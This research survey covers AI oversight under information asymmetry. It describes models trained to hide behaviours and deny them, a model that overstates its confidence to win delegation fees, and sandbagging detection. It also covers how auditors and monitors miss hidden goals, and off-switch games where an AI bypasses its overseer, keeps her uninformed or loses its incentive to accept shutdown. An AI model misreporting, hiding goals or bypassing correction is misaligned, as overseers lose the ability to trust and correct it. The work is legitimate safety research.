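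Two of the small models show why it is hard to judge what an AI knows from what it does. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B both recommended nearly the same flights to everyone, with differences of $13 and $14. But Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, while GPT-5-nano found the financial information and hardly used it. Someone who saw only the recommendations could not have told which model usually lacked the information and which had it but made little use of it. Similarly, an overseer who sees an AI behave the same way whether or not she is suspicious cannot tell whether the AI is unaware of her suspicion or knows about it and doesn't act on it.

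Whether hiding information from the models helped depended on which information was hidden. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked access to the user's finances, most of the difference in flight prices disappeared. When they blocked employment instead, the difference in GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations grew by 40%, because the model relied more on the remaining information. An overseer who hides her test results could have the same problem if other signs of her opinion remain visible.

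The users were fictional and either clearly rich or clearly poor, which made wealth easier to infer than it would be from a real inbox. They also did not oversee the models, and the models gained nothing from a higher price. The experiment shows that models act on private facts about a person without being instructed to, but it gives no evidence that they do so to pursue goals of their own.

### Knowing the user's beliefs and predicting her choice

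Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, did give a model such a goal, and also told it the other player's beliefs. In their two-round game, a user decides whether to delegate a task to an AI agent or do it herself. The agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy or hard, and it reports either high or low confidence. The user pays it a fee of 0.10 whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. A completed task is worth 1 to her, and doing it herself costs her 0.50, so she should delegate only if she thinks the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

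She does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic (willing to misreport if it benefits from doing so), or whether it is able, meaning that it gets mostly easy tasks. Suppose she thinks all four combinations are equally likely, so that half of all tasks are easy, and knows that strategic agents always report high confidence. High reports then come from all the easy tasks, which make up half of the total, and from strategic agents' hard tasks, which make up a quarter. Two-thirds of high reports are therefore about easy tasks. The chance of success after a high report is (2/3) × 0.85 + (1/3) × 0.15, or about 62%, so she should delegate even though she knows about the misreporting.

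Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. They told it that it was strategic and able, what the payoffs were, how the user makes decisions, and whether the task was hard. They also gave it the exact probabilities the user assigned to the agent being honest and to the agent being able. They varied her beliefs and the importance of the first round, and collected 4,000 reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. It did so more often when the user trusted it more, and nearly all of that increase was associated with its own estimate of how likely she was to delegate.

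That estimate was too low. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the probability of delegation at 68% on average. When its reputation was good enough to guarantee the second fee even after a failure, it predicted less than half of that fee. Its choices were consistent with these mistaken predictions. When the payoffs it predicted for the two reports differed, it chose the one with the higher predicted payoff 95% of the time.

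The incentive also made the same model more overconfident when it answered mathematics questions without being told its chance of success. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

Arghal and colleagues told the model to maximise its fees, so their result is weak evidence of how often a model would misreport on its own initiative. It is better evidence of how much an AI gains from knowing about a person. The model knew the user's full type and the rule she used to turn beliefs into choices, but it still got her choices wrong. When the only equilibrium was for the agent to report high confidence on every hard task, the model did so on 72% of them. A modeller who assumed that an AI with complete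 knowledge of its overseer's type responds perfectly would have overestimated how far this model exploited the user's trust.

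## What overseers know about an AI's goals

The overseer in the opening example knows that 20% of systems are misaligned and that her test flags half of those. Real overseers know neither number. Members of the public predict an AI's choices badly, and auditors often fail to find a goal that someone has hidden in a model. On the other hand, overseers can examine an AI in ways that no employer can examine a job candidate, and an AI may not know its own goals well.

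### What people expect an AI to choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when it decided on a user's behalf. They saw the exact instructions that the model received, and they earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. Four of the decisions were:

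| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a game where defecting always pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess in "two-thirds of the average" | 51 | 49 | 24 |

He and colleagues scored the average prediction on a scale from 0 (matching people's own average) to 1 (matching GPT-4o's). The scores for the nine decisions were between 0.08 and 0.20. Even these are a little too high, because the measure uses only distance and ignores direction. On the bet, people expected GPT-4o to risk more than they did themselves. It risked much less, but their prediction still scored 0.15.

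Participants also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. For the other decisions, the equivalent figure was between 1.5 and 4.9. The same pattern appeared for a decision they had not made themselves, so they were not just repeating remembered answers. People with more experience of AI did not predict better. A second group of 300 people predicted other people's choices. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

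Two overseers with different tastes may therefore disagree about the same AI. They could do so even if they started from the same prior, because each might treat her own choice as evidence of what people are like and expect a model trained on human text to be similar. But a prior that produced these average predictions would not be correct.

He and colleagues derived from a mathematical model that such errors lead people to delegate too much, but they did not measure whether people do. In the model, a person facing an unfamiliar decision can guess, accept a loss to learn the right answer, or let the AI choose. Suppose guessing gives her an average loss of 1, and the AI's choice is always wrong by an amount b, which gives her a loss of b². If she perceives only a fifth of the AI's error, she expects a loss of (0.2b)². When b is 2, delegating gives her a loss of 4, but she expects a loss of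 0.16. She therefore delegates whenever learning the answer would mean a loss of more than 0.16, although even guessing would be better.

In this model, a better AI can leave the overseer worse off. If b is 5.1, she expects to lose 1.04 by delegating, so she never delegates. If b falls to 4.9, she expects to lose 0.96, so she delegates when learning the answer would reduce her payoff by more than that, and she actually loses about 24.

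The participants were not professional overseers, and GPT-4o answered without reasoning first. He et al. accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto a model will last longer, because people with different tastes cannot all be right about the same model.

### What people expect of an AI opponent

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played "guess two-thirds of the average" in groups of three. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0 was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone shared the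 prize.

All the students played against people first, so practice may explain part of the drop. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions of the game before the relevant round against people. In those sessions the drop was 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

Both models guessed 50. A guess of 23 is right if the two opponents average about 40, and a guess of 29 is right if they average about 51, so the guesses the students made against people would have worked better against the models. Their mistake didn't keep them from winning, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who guess 50. A student who learned only that she had won would have had no reason to change her mind about the models.

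Barak and Costa-Gomes write that people "lack an established prior" about how language models behave in a given task. The two experiments support this. In the same game, the students expected too much reasoning from the models of 2023, while the participants in the other experiment expected too little from GPT-4o. Models also change quickly. Most of the models in Kim's later study guessed far below 50, so a prior that was correct for one generation could be wrong for the next.

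### Searching for a hidden goal

Professional overseers can investigate a model before they decide what to expect of it. To measure how much they can find, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, then ask auditors to discover it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit these behaviours. According to Anthropic's summary of the benchmark, models that had learned their behaviour from documents confessed in over 50% of tests before this secrecy training and in under 2% after the strongest version of it.

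The auditor was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could name ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues varied which tools it had besides ordinary chat. Some tools let the auditor write the start of the audited model's reply or give that model raw text to continue. Others read or changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

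In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested a different tool on the same models. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes such models describe their own behaviour.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many reply openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many texts to continue | 58.0% |
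| Chat and the best tool using activations | 44% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and the introspection adapter | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the best alternative to their adapter, but AuditBench reports a best result of 58%, so the adapter's lead may be small.

Limited access was only part of the auditor's difficulty. Without the helper model, the auditor did no better when it could write the start of the model's replies or give the model text to continue than when it could only chat. It never used the text-continuation option in two-thirds of the runs where that option was available. The honesty tool hurt the auditor's performance because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

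The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but 22.2% of the time with models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. With the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

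#### Finding the goal behind the habits

Most of these behaviours are habits. To predict what an AI will do in a new situation, an overseer needs to know the goal behind them, and another test shows that the goal is harder to find. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

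Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of hours of researchers' work. An AI auditor described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found the objective in 13% of its runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many auditors.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave auditors a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to preserve much of the information in the activation. Auditors with this tool could find the objective without seeing any training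 data. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) puts their success rate at 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines.

Auditors who could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately. Auditors who could also search the data from later training did worse because they mostly searched that data instead. Answers from a copy of this model disclosed 16 of the 52 biases with the introspection adapter and 2 without it, but they never included the goal that connected the biases.

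#### What the success rates leave out

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model is hiding its abilities. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to do this, and that ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses described hiding abilities, compared with 15.8% of responses from misaligned models that were not hiding any. If the overseer's prior is 20%, one such response raises her probability to

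(0.2 × 0.33) / (0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 0.158) ≈ 0.34

The overseer needs both response rates for the calculation, but she can measure the first only on models deliberately trained to hide their abilities. A model that developed the same tendency by accident might respond differently. *Diff Mining* cites an argument that narrow training of this kind leaves traces that make models unrealistically easy to detect. If so, the overseer will overestimate how many misaligned systems her test catches and trust a clean result too much.

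The success rates could also understate what current auditors can do, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But the AuditBench auditor knew there was something to find, while an overseer who finds nothing in a new model has to consider that there may be nothing there.

### The overseer's own advantages

An overseer can give an AI the same task many times, changing one detail, without the AI remembering the earlier attempts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that produces random numbers, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min", which misled the model. When the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. A complete investigation costs about $1–2.

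An overseer can send an AI two versions of a message and compare its replies. The AI can imagine how she would respond to a different message, but it cannot run the same comparison on her. She can investigate a behaviour this way only if she has noticed it and can reproduce the conditions that cause it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that there is no clean edit to a message that would show whether a model acted on an unstated belief that it was being tested.

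Developers can also read activations and trace what they find to the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to the user as a native speaker of the other language. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

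Descriptions of a model's activations contain false claims, and researchers have mostly checked the parts that are easy to check. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions matched the right conversation in all 320 comparisons. The test covered only claims that researchers could check against the conversation, not claims about the model's own processing.

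To test something closer to the reasons for a model's behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change what the model did. Three tools for reading activations, including this one, gave the AI no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they described the feature as its cause in only 0.6% of cases. Attributing a goal to a model means making a claim about why it acts, and an overseer may be able to read what the model is representing without learning that.

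An overseer may not need a full explanation to intervene. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model with its version from before the last stage of training, which no employer can do with a person. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internals with those of other models. This comparison isolated three planted objectives, one of them to promote an invented dessert brand, and suppressing what it isolated reduced their expression from 1.000 to 0.000. All three were deliberately absent from the comparison models, so the result does not show that the method would find a goal that every model had picked up from similar data.

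In Harsanyi's terms, a developer who chooses the training data partly designs the lottery that draws the AI's type, but she does not know the probabilities that her choices produce. A company that only rents access to the model knows even less, and the figure for chat alone is probably the best guide to its position.

### Whether an AI knows its own goals

Harsanyi's framework assumes that each player knows its own type, but language models often cannot describe theirs. Shenoy and colleagues asked models of three sizes about behaviours they had learned in training. Without an adapter, each model described its behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. With the adapter, the largest model's rate reached 77.3%. The models evidently contained information about their behaviour that they did not report without help. Sheshadri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion because many of their models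 confessed before the secrecy training.

A model can also fail to report what it has worked out about other things. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, tried to tell when a book was written or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so this kind of gap may shrink as models improve.

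If a model had special access to its own workings, it should predict itself better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's responses to edited prompts. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, and earlier similar experiments gave mixed results.

What an AI must know to "know its type" depends on how the modeller uses the type. A strategy assigns an action to each type, which requires only that the AI's behaviour depend on its goals. For example, a model trained to fake test results can do so in the right circumstances without being able to say that it has this habit. Equilibrium also requires each type's strategy to be the best one by that type's own payoffs. An AI that reaches such a strategy by reasoning has to know roughly what it wants.

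A modeller can handle an AI's uncertainty about its own goals by defining its type as what it knows about them and treating the goals themselves as another unknown. In the opening example, successful sabotage is worth 2 to a misaligned AI. Suppose instead that the AI thinks successful sabotage is worth 2 with probability q and nothing otherwise. If it has an even chance of being halted, and a halted attempt is worth −1, the expected value of sabotage is 0.5 × 2q − 0.5 × 1 = q − 0.5. The AI therefore attempts sabotage only if q is greater than 0.5. Doubt about its goals makes this AI safer, but it would not have the same effect on an AI that acted from habit, without making the calculation.

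It is also unclear whose goals are meant. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypotheses. In one, the goals belong to the assistant character that training selects, and people can describe them in ordinary psychological terms. In the other, the underlying network has its own goals and only plays that character. The paper also argues that networks may use distinctions for which people have no concept. If a goal depended on such a distinction, an overseer could not list it among the possible types, let alone share a prior about it. No one knows whether any model has such a goal.

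### How lopsided the information is

Reversed information asymmetry does not require the AI to know its own goals. The earlier comparison of models listed these goals as known only to the AI, but for some systems, neither player may know them. Asking the AI about its goals would then be of limited use, even if it answered honestly.

A developer may well know more about an AI than it knows about her when it comes to behaviour she can reproduce. She can measure how often the AI does something, while the models that tried to imitate individuals could barely tell one person from another. She is at the greatest disadvantage with goals that affect behaviour only in situations she has not thought of or cannot stage. She lacks a correct prior for these goals and does not know how often her tests would miss one.

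The premise therefore fits some pairs of AI and overseer much better than others. It fits best when an AI has worked with a company's emails and plans for months, and the company can examine the AI only by chatting with it. It fits least well before release, when a developer can rerun and inspect the model, and the model has seen little about her beyond what she chose to show it.

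## Deference games with a common prior

An AI with exactly the same goals as its overseer may still have a reason to act without her approval, because each may know something the other does not. Researchers have studied this in games where both players receive the same payoff and start from the same prior. The games differ mainly in who has private information, so comparing them shows what difference this makes when the players share the same goals. In these games, the AI *defers* when it lets the overseer decide whether an action goes ahead.

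### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave all the private information to the human. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to its overseer, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U. The robot knows only the prior from which Nature draws it, but its payoff is the same as hers. It has three options:

- It can bypass her and act at once, and both receive U.
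- It can switch itself off, and both receive 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it act, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot act when the action is worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected payoff from waiting, minus the expected payoff from the better of its other two options:

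Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational overseer lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. So a robot that waits gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. It would get both if it acted at once and neither if it switched itself off. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose that the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the difference, Δ, is 3. If the robot were 99% sure the action was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so it would still wait, but would gain only 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here the information is the overseer's decision.

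The argument works only if the robot treats the human's decision as depending on U. If it treated being switched off as a random event unrelated to U, waiting would give it U some of the time and 0 the rest. On average, that could never beat the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off.

#### An overseer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e, so Δ is 3 − 10e. The robot defers only if she errs less than 30% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it defers only if she errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

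They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the overseer's willingness to let the robot act increases with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term with σ² is the value of what the robot learns from her decision, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The other term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

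Learning more about an overseer's preferences therefore makes the robot less tolerant of her mistakes. This is a concern if an AI has learned from human text what people want. However, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o expected people to be more rational than they are. In this game, an AI with that bias would underestimate e and so defer more readily than its own payoffs justify.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, pointed out that an overseer who makes mistakes is not a rational player, as game theory normally requires. They solved this with Harsanyi's construction. Nature first draws the value of the action and then the overseer's type, and the robot sees neither draw. One type has the same payoffs as the robot and the other has the opposite payoffs, so the second type's best choice is the worst one for the real overseer. An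 overseer who errs 20% of the time becomes a rational player with a 20% chance of being the opposite type.

This version works for any beliefs about U, and it allows the overseer to make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G the average gain if it is good, and L the average loss if it is bad. Acting at once is better than waiting if

p × P(she stops a good action) × G > (1 − p) × P(she stops a bad action) × L

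In words, a robot that shares the overseer's goals should bypass her if the good actions she would stop are worth more than the losses she would prevent. This can happen only if she is overcautious. In the example, suppose she never stops a good action but lets 90% of bad ones through. Waiting is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.3, and acting without her is worth 4, so the robot defers. If she instead stops every bad action and half of the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.5, so the robot acts without her.

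### Facts that only the AI knows

In the off-switch game, the overseer knows everything that matters to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player knows only part of this information. The robot, here called an assistant, still has the same three options, and the players still share their payoffs and prior.

In their main example, an overseer wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code to do it. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the AI knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

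| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, the overseer has to decide without knowing which code the AI has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

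The players do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human responds to requests as before, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, the highest they can reach. The whole gain comes from the case where she has version 1.0 and the code is legacy. She would have stopped that code because it might have been modern. So an AI may be right to bypass an overseer who is perfectly rational and whose goals it shares. If the AI could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the expected payoff would rise to 2.

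Garber and colleagues prove that if the overseer knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without any loss, even if neither player knows all the facts. They also prove that the AI never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the overseer knows. This applies to an AI with full knowledge of its overseer's type, because it would learn nothing new from her decision.

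#### Changing what each player knows

It might seem that an AI would defer more if its overseer knew more or if it knew less itself. Garber and colleagues show that both changes can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the file example, the overseer's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
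| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the overseer can see only the first digit of her version number, the best strategy is for the AI to always wait. She lets the code run only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the AI should run code A without asking and wait only with code B. When the AI waits, she knows the code is B, so she lets the code run on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 4/3.

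In this example, the human can infer from the AI's request which code she is deciding about, but only if the AI does not ask about both. Even if the AI always asked, seeing the full version number would help her a little, because she would let the code run on version 1.1 as well as 2.0, for an expected payoff of 7/6. Seeing the number helps her more when she also knows which code she is deciding about.

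Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an AI decides whether to fix the bugs in a programmer's code or wait. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should wait unless there are many, but if it cannot tell "some" from "many", it should wait only when there are few.

#### Limited communication

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI waits more often if it can directly report everything it has observed, but not always if it can report only some of it. If waiting is partly a way to send information, either ability might be expected to make the AI wait more often.

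In their example, the AI could have made any of three observations. Without messages, its best strategy is to always wait, for an expected payoff of 7.5. With two messages, it can wait after two of the observations, telling the overseer which one it made, and act without asking after the third, for an expected payoff of 9.75. With three messages, it can report every observation and go back to always waiting, for 10.25. The third observation can be made arbitrarily likely without changing these numbers, so an AI with two messages might hardly ever defer. With the example's exact payoffs, always waiting would also give 9.75 with two messages, but slightly increasing one payoff makes acting after the third observation strictly better.

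An overseer who has time to read only a short summary of each request is in a similar position to one whose AI has too few messages. Giving an AI a slightly better way to explain itself could therefore lead it to ask less, even though both players are better off.

So far, the overseer has drawn the right conclusion from the AI's decision to ask her. Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who ignores that decision and relies only on her own observations. Giving either player more information can still have unexpected effects on how often the AI defers. But giving this overseer more information can also lower the expected payoff, so even an AI that shares her goals may have a reason to keep her less informed.

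### Requests that cost something

Asking carries no penalty in the games above. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds one penalty for asking and another for checking. At each step, the AI chooses to act or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses to trust it or check. She can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and she checks. Neither player has private information.

Overman and Bayati prove that if an AI gains by switching from asking to acting, the switch does not make the overseer worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, a single function must track how much each player gains or loses by changing its own strategy. Second, the overseer must not benefit from being asked in any way that this function leaves out. Both conditions always hold when the players have identical payoffs.

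They also trained two language models to play the game in scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One model played the AI and the other the overseer, and both lost points for unsafe actions, for asking and for checking. After training, the model in the AI's role asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model in the overseer's role checked at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. The models learned to coordinate without communicating in any other way. But they trained on the same reward, and no human took part, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a person would respond to an AI's requests.

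### Private information on both sides

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, used the same choices but gave each player private information. The overseer knows her own preferences, and the AI knows how good its proposed action is. Tong illustrates the game with a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but the human operator cannot see this.

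If the bracket is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to the operator on average. If the bracket is failing, the stack will probably topple, and the retrieval is worth −840. Under the common prior, the bracket is failing with probability 0.30. The robot assigns a 50% chance to the operator having these preferences and a 50% chance to her wanting the retrieval to go ahead whether or not the bracket is sound. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, and checking subtracts nothing.

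Suppose that the operator does have these preferences and that the robot knows the bracket is failing. If she does not treat a request as evidence about the bracket, she decides using her prior, which makes the retrieval worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = 49

She therefore lets it go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the probability of a failing bracket was above 430 / (430 + 840), or about 0.34. The robot expects a request to change nothing, so it does not give up 100 to make one. It carries out the retrieval, at an expected loss of 840.

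Now suppose that both players understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing. A request raises the operator's probability from 0.30 to 1, and she stops the retrieval. When the bracket is failing, asking has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 840 and always costs 100. Averaged over sound and failing brackets, the gain compared with never asking is

0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

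#### Why the request carries no weight

The two cases have the same payoffs, prior and sensor readings, and differ only in what the operator takes a request to mean. Both outcomes are Bayesian equilibria. If she would ignore a request, the robot does best not to send one, and if the robot never sends one, she never learns that it would have been a warning. A common prior is therefore not enough to predict which outcome will occur.

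The robot shares the operator's goals, so she has no reason to suspect it of lying. Its request lacks credibility because she does not know under what conditions the robot sends one. The interface may not present the request as a warning, or she may never have learned the robot's rule for asking. Requests would also lack credibility if the robot asked before every retrieval, because each one would leave her probability at 0.30.

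Once a request is credible, her prior no longer affects what she does. She will stop the retrieval whether she started at 0.30 or 0.03, because the request raises her probability to 1. The robot should then report a failing bracket whenever it thinks the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 0.12. This threshold does not depend on how common failing brackets are. If the players understand each other's strategies, they can make the right decision in this game without agreeing on the probability of a hazard.

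An AI can also miss what its overseer is trying to tell it, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows with a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The robot does not know which of two shapes she wants. At one point, someone working alone would have to place the next block on the side to build shape A, but could place it on the side or on top to build shape B. Suppose that the robot gives A a probability of 0.25 and she places her block on the side. If it assumes that she is choosing as she would alone, its new probability is

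0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it finishes B. If the overseer had placed the block on top, the robot would have been certain of B. Whenever this robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, an overseer who wants A cannot correct it. A robot that expected her to choose informative moves would infer that she wanted A, since an overseer who wanted B would have placed the block on top.

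#### How repeated play helps

If the robot and the operator face the same bracket many times, the operator can learn from the results. When the bracket is failing, 90% of retrievals end with a toppled stack or a dropped item. These accidents never happen when the bracket is sound, so a single one convinces her that it is failing. The robot then has a reason to ask her to stop a retrieval, because she will do it.

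She learns more slowly if the signs are less clear. Tong shows that the expected number of retrievals before she is willing to step in is at least

(log-odds of the threshold − log-odds of her prior) / η

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and η is the average amount of evidence from one retrieval. Suppose that the threshold is still 0.34 but her prior is 0.03, and that the only sign is a delay, which occurs in 20% of retrievals with a failing bracket and 10% with a sound one. She would need between 63 and 79 retrievals on average. Throughout that time, the robot would know about the hazard and carry on.

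The robot can also ask even though the operator will ignore the request this round. Tong assumes that she takes it into account from the next round on. The robot loses 100 by asking, and the first retrieval still goes ahead, but she can stop the later ones. Asking this way is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop is above 0.12/γ, where γ is the weight the players give the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If γ is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13.

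This calculation assumes that she knows the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, and that she is just slow to react. It does not explain how she would learn the robot's rule. An operator who did not know the rule would have to infer it from what happened after earlier requests, which is impossible if the robot has never sent any.

### What the assumptions hide

The results above depend on the AI sharing its overseer's preferences. In the off-switch example, suppose the robot receives 10 whenever it acts, whatever the action is worth to the overseer. Waiting for a rational overseer is then worth 7 to the robot and acting is worth 10, so it acts. It is still as uncertain about her preferences, but that uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to wait.

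Overman and Bayati consider players whose payoffs at each step have a shared part and a private part no larger than κ. They prove that when the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the overseer loses at most 4κ / (1 − γ). If κ is 1 and γ is 0.95, this bound is 80, so even private parts of at most 1 per step could allow a large total loss.

Assuming shared goals also means the overseer doesn't have to work out what the AI's goals are. In the file example, the AI's best strategy is to run legacy code without asking, but an AI with other goals might do the same to avoid being stopped. The overseer does not have to tell the two apart, because the second kind of AI has a prior probability of 0. If she gave it a positive probability, she might prefer an AI that always asked, even if that lowered the payoff. The next section covers games in which the AI's goals may conflict with hers.

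Shared goals do not guarantee deference either. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI that is uncertain about human preferences might not value learning about them, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it the real ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the overseer's decision. A robot with another source of information, such as training on human text, might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

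The off-switch game also assumes that the robot's prior is correct, meaning it matches the distribution from which Nature draws U. A robot whose prior wrongly ruled out harm would expect to gain nothing by waiting, and if it thought the overseer might make a mistake, it would bypass her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programmers misspecify the possible reward functions, and the system loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for considering systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly, instead of an entire prior being right.

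Designers might try to make an AI's errors safer by choosing its prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) raises the question of whether they could use what they know about human preferences to design priors that favour deferring. Such a prior might have to be deliberately wrong, for example by making the AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value of what it did, especially when it had many possible actions.

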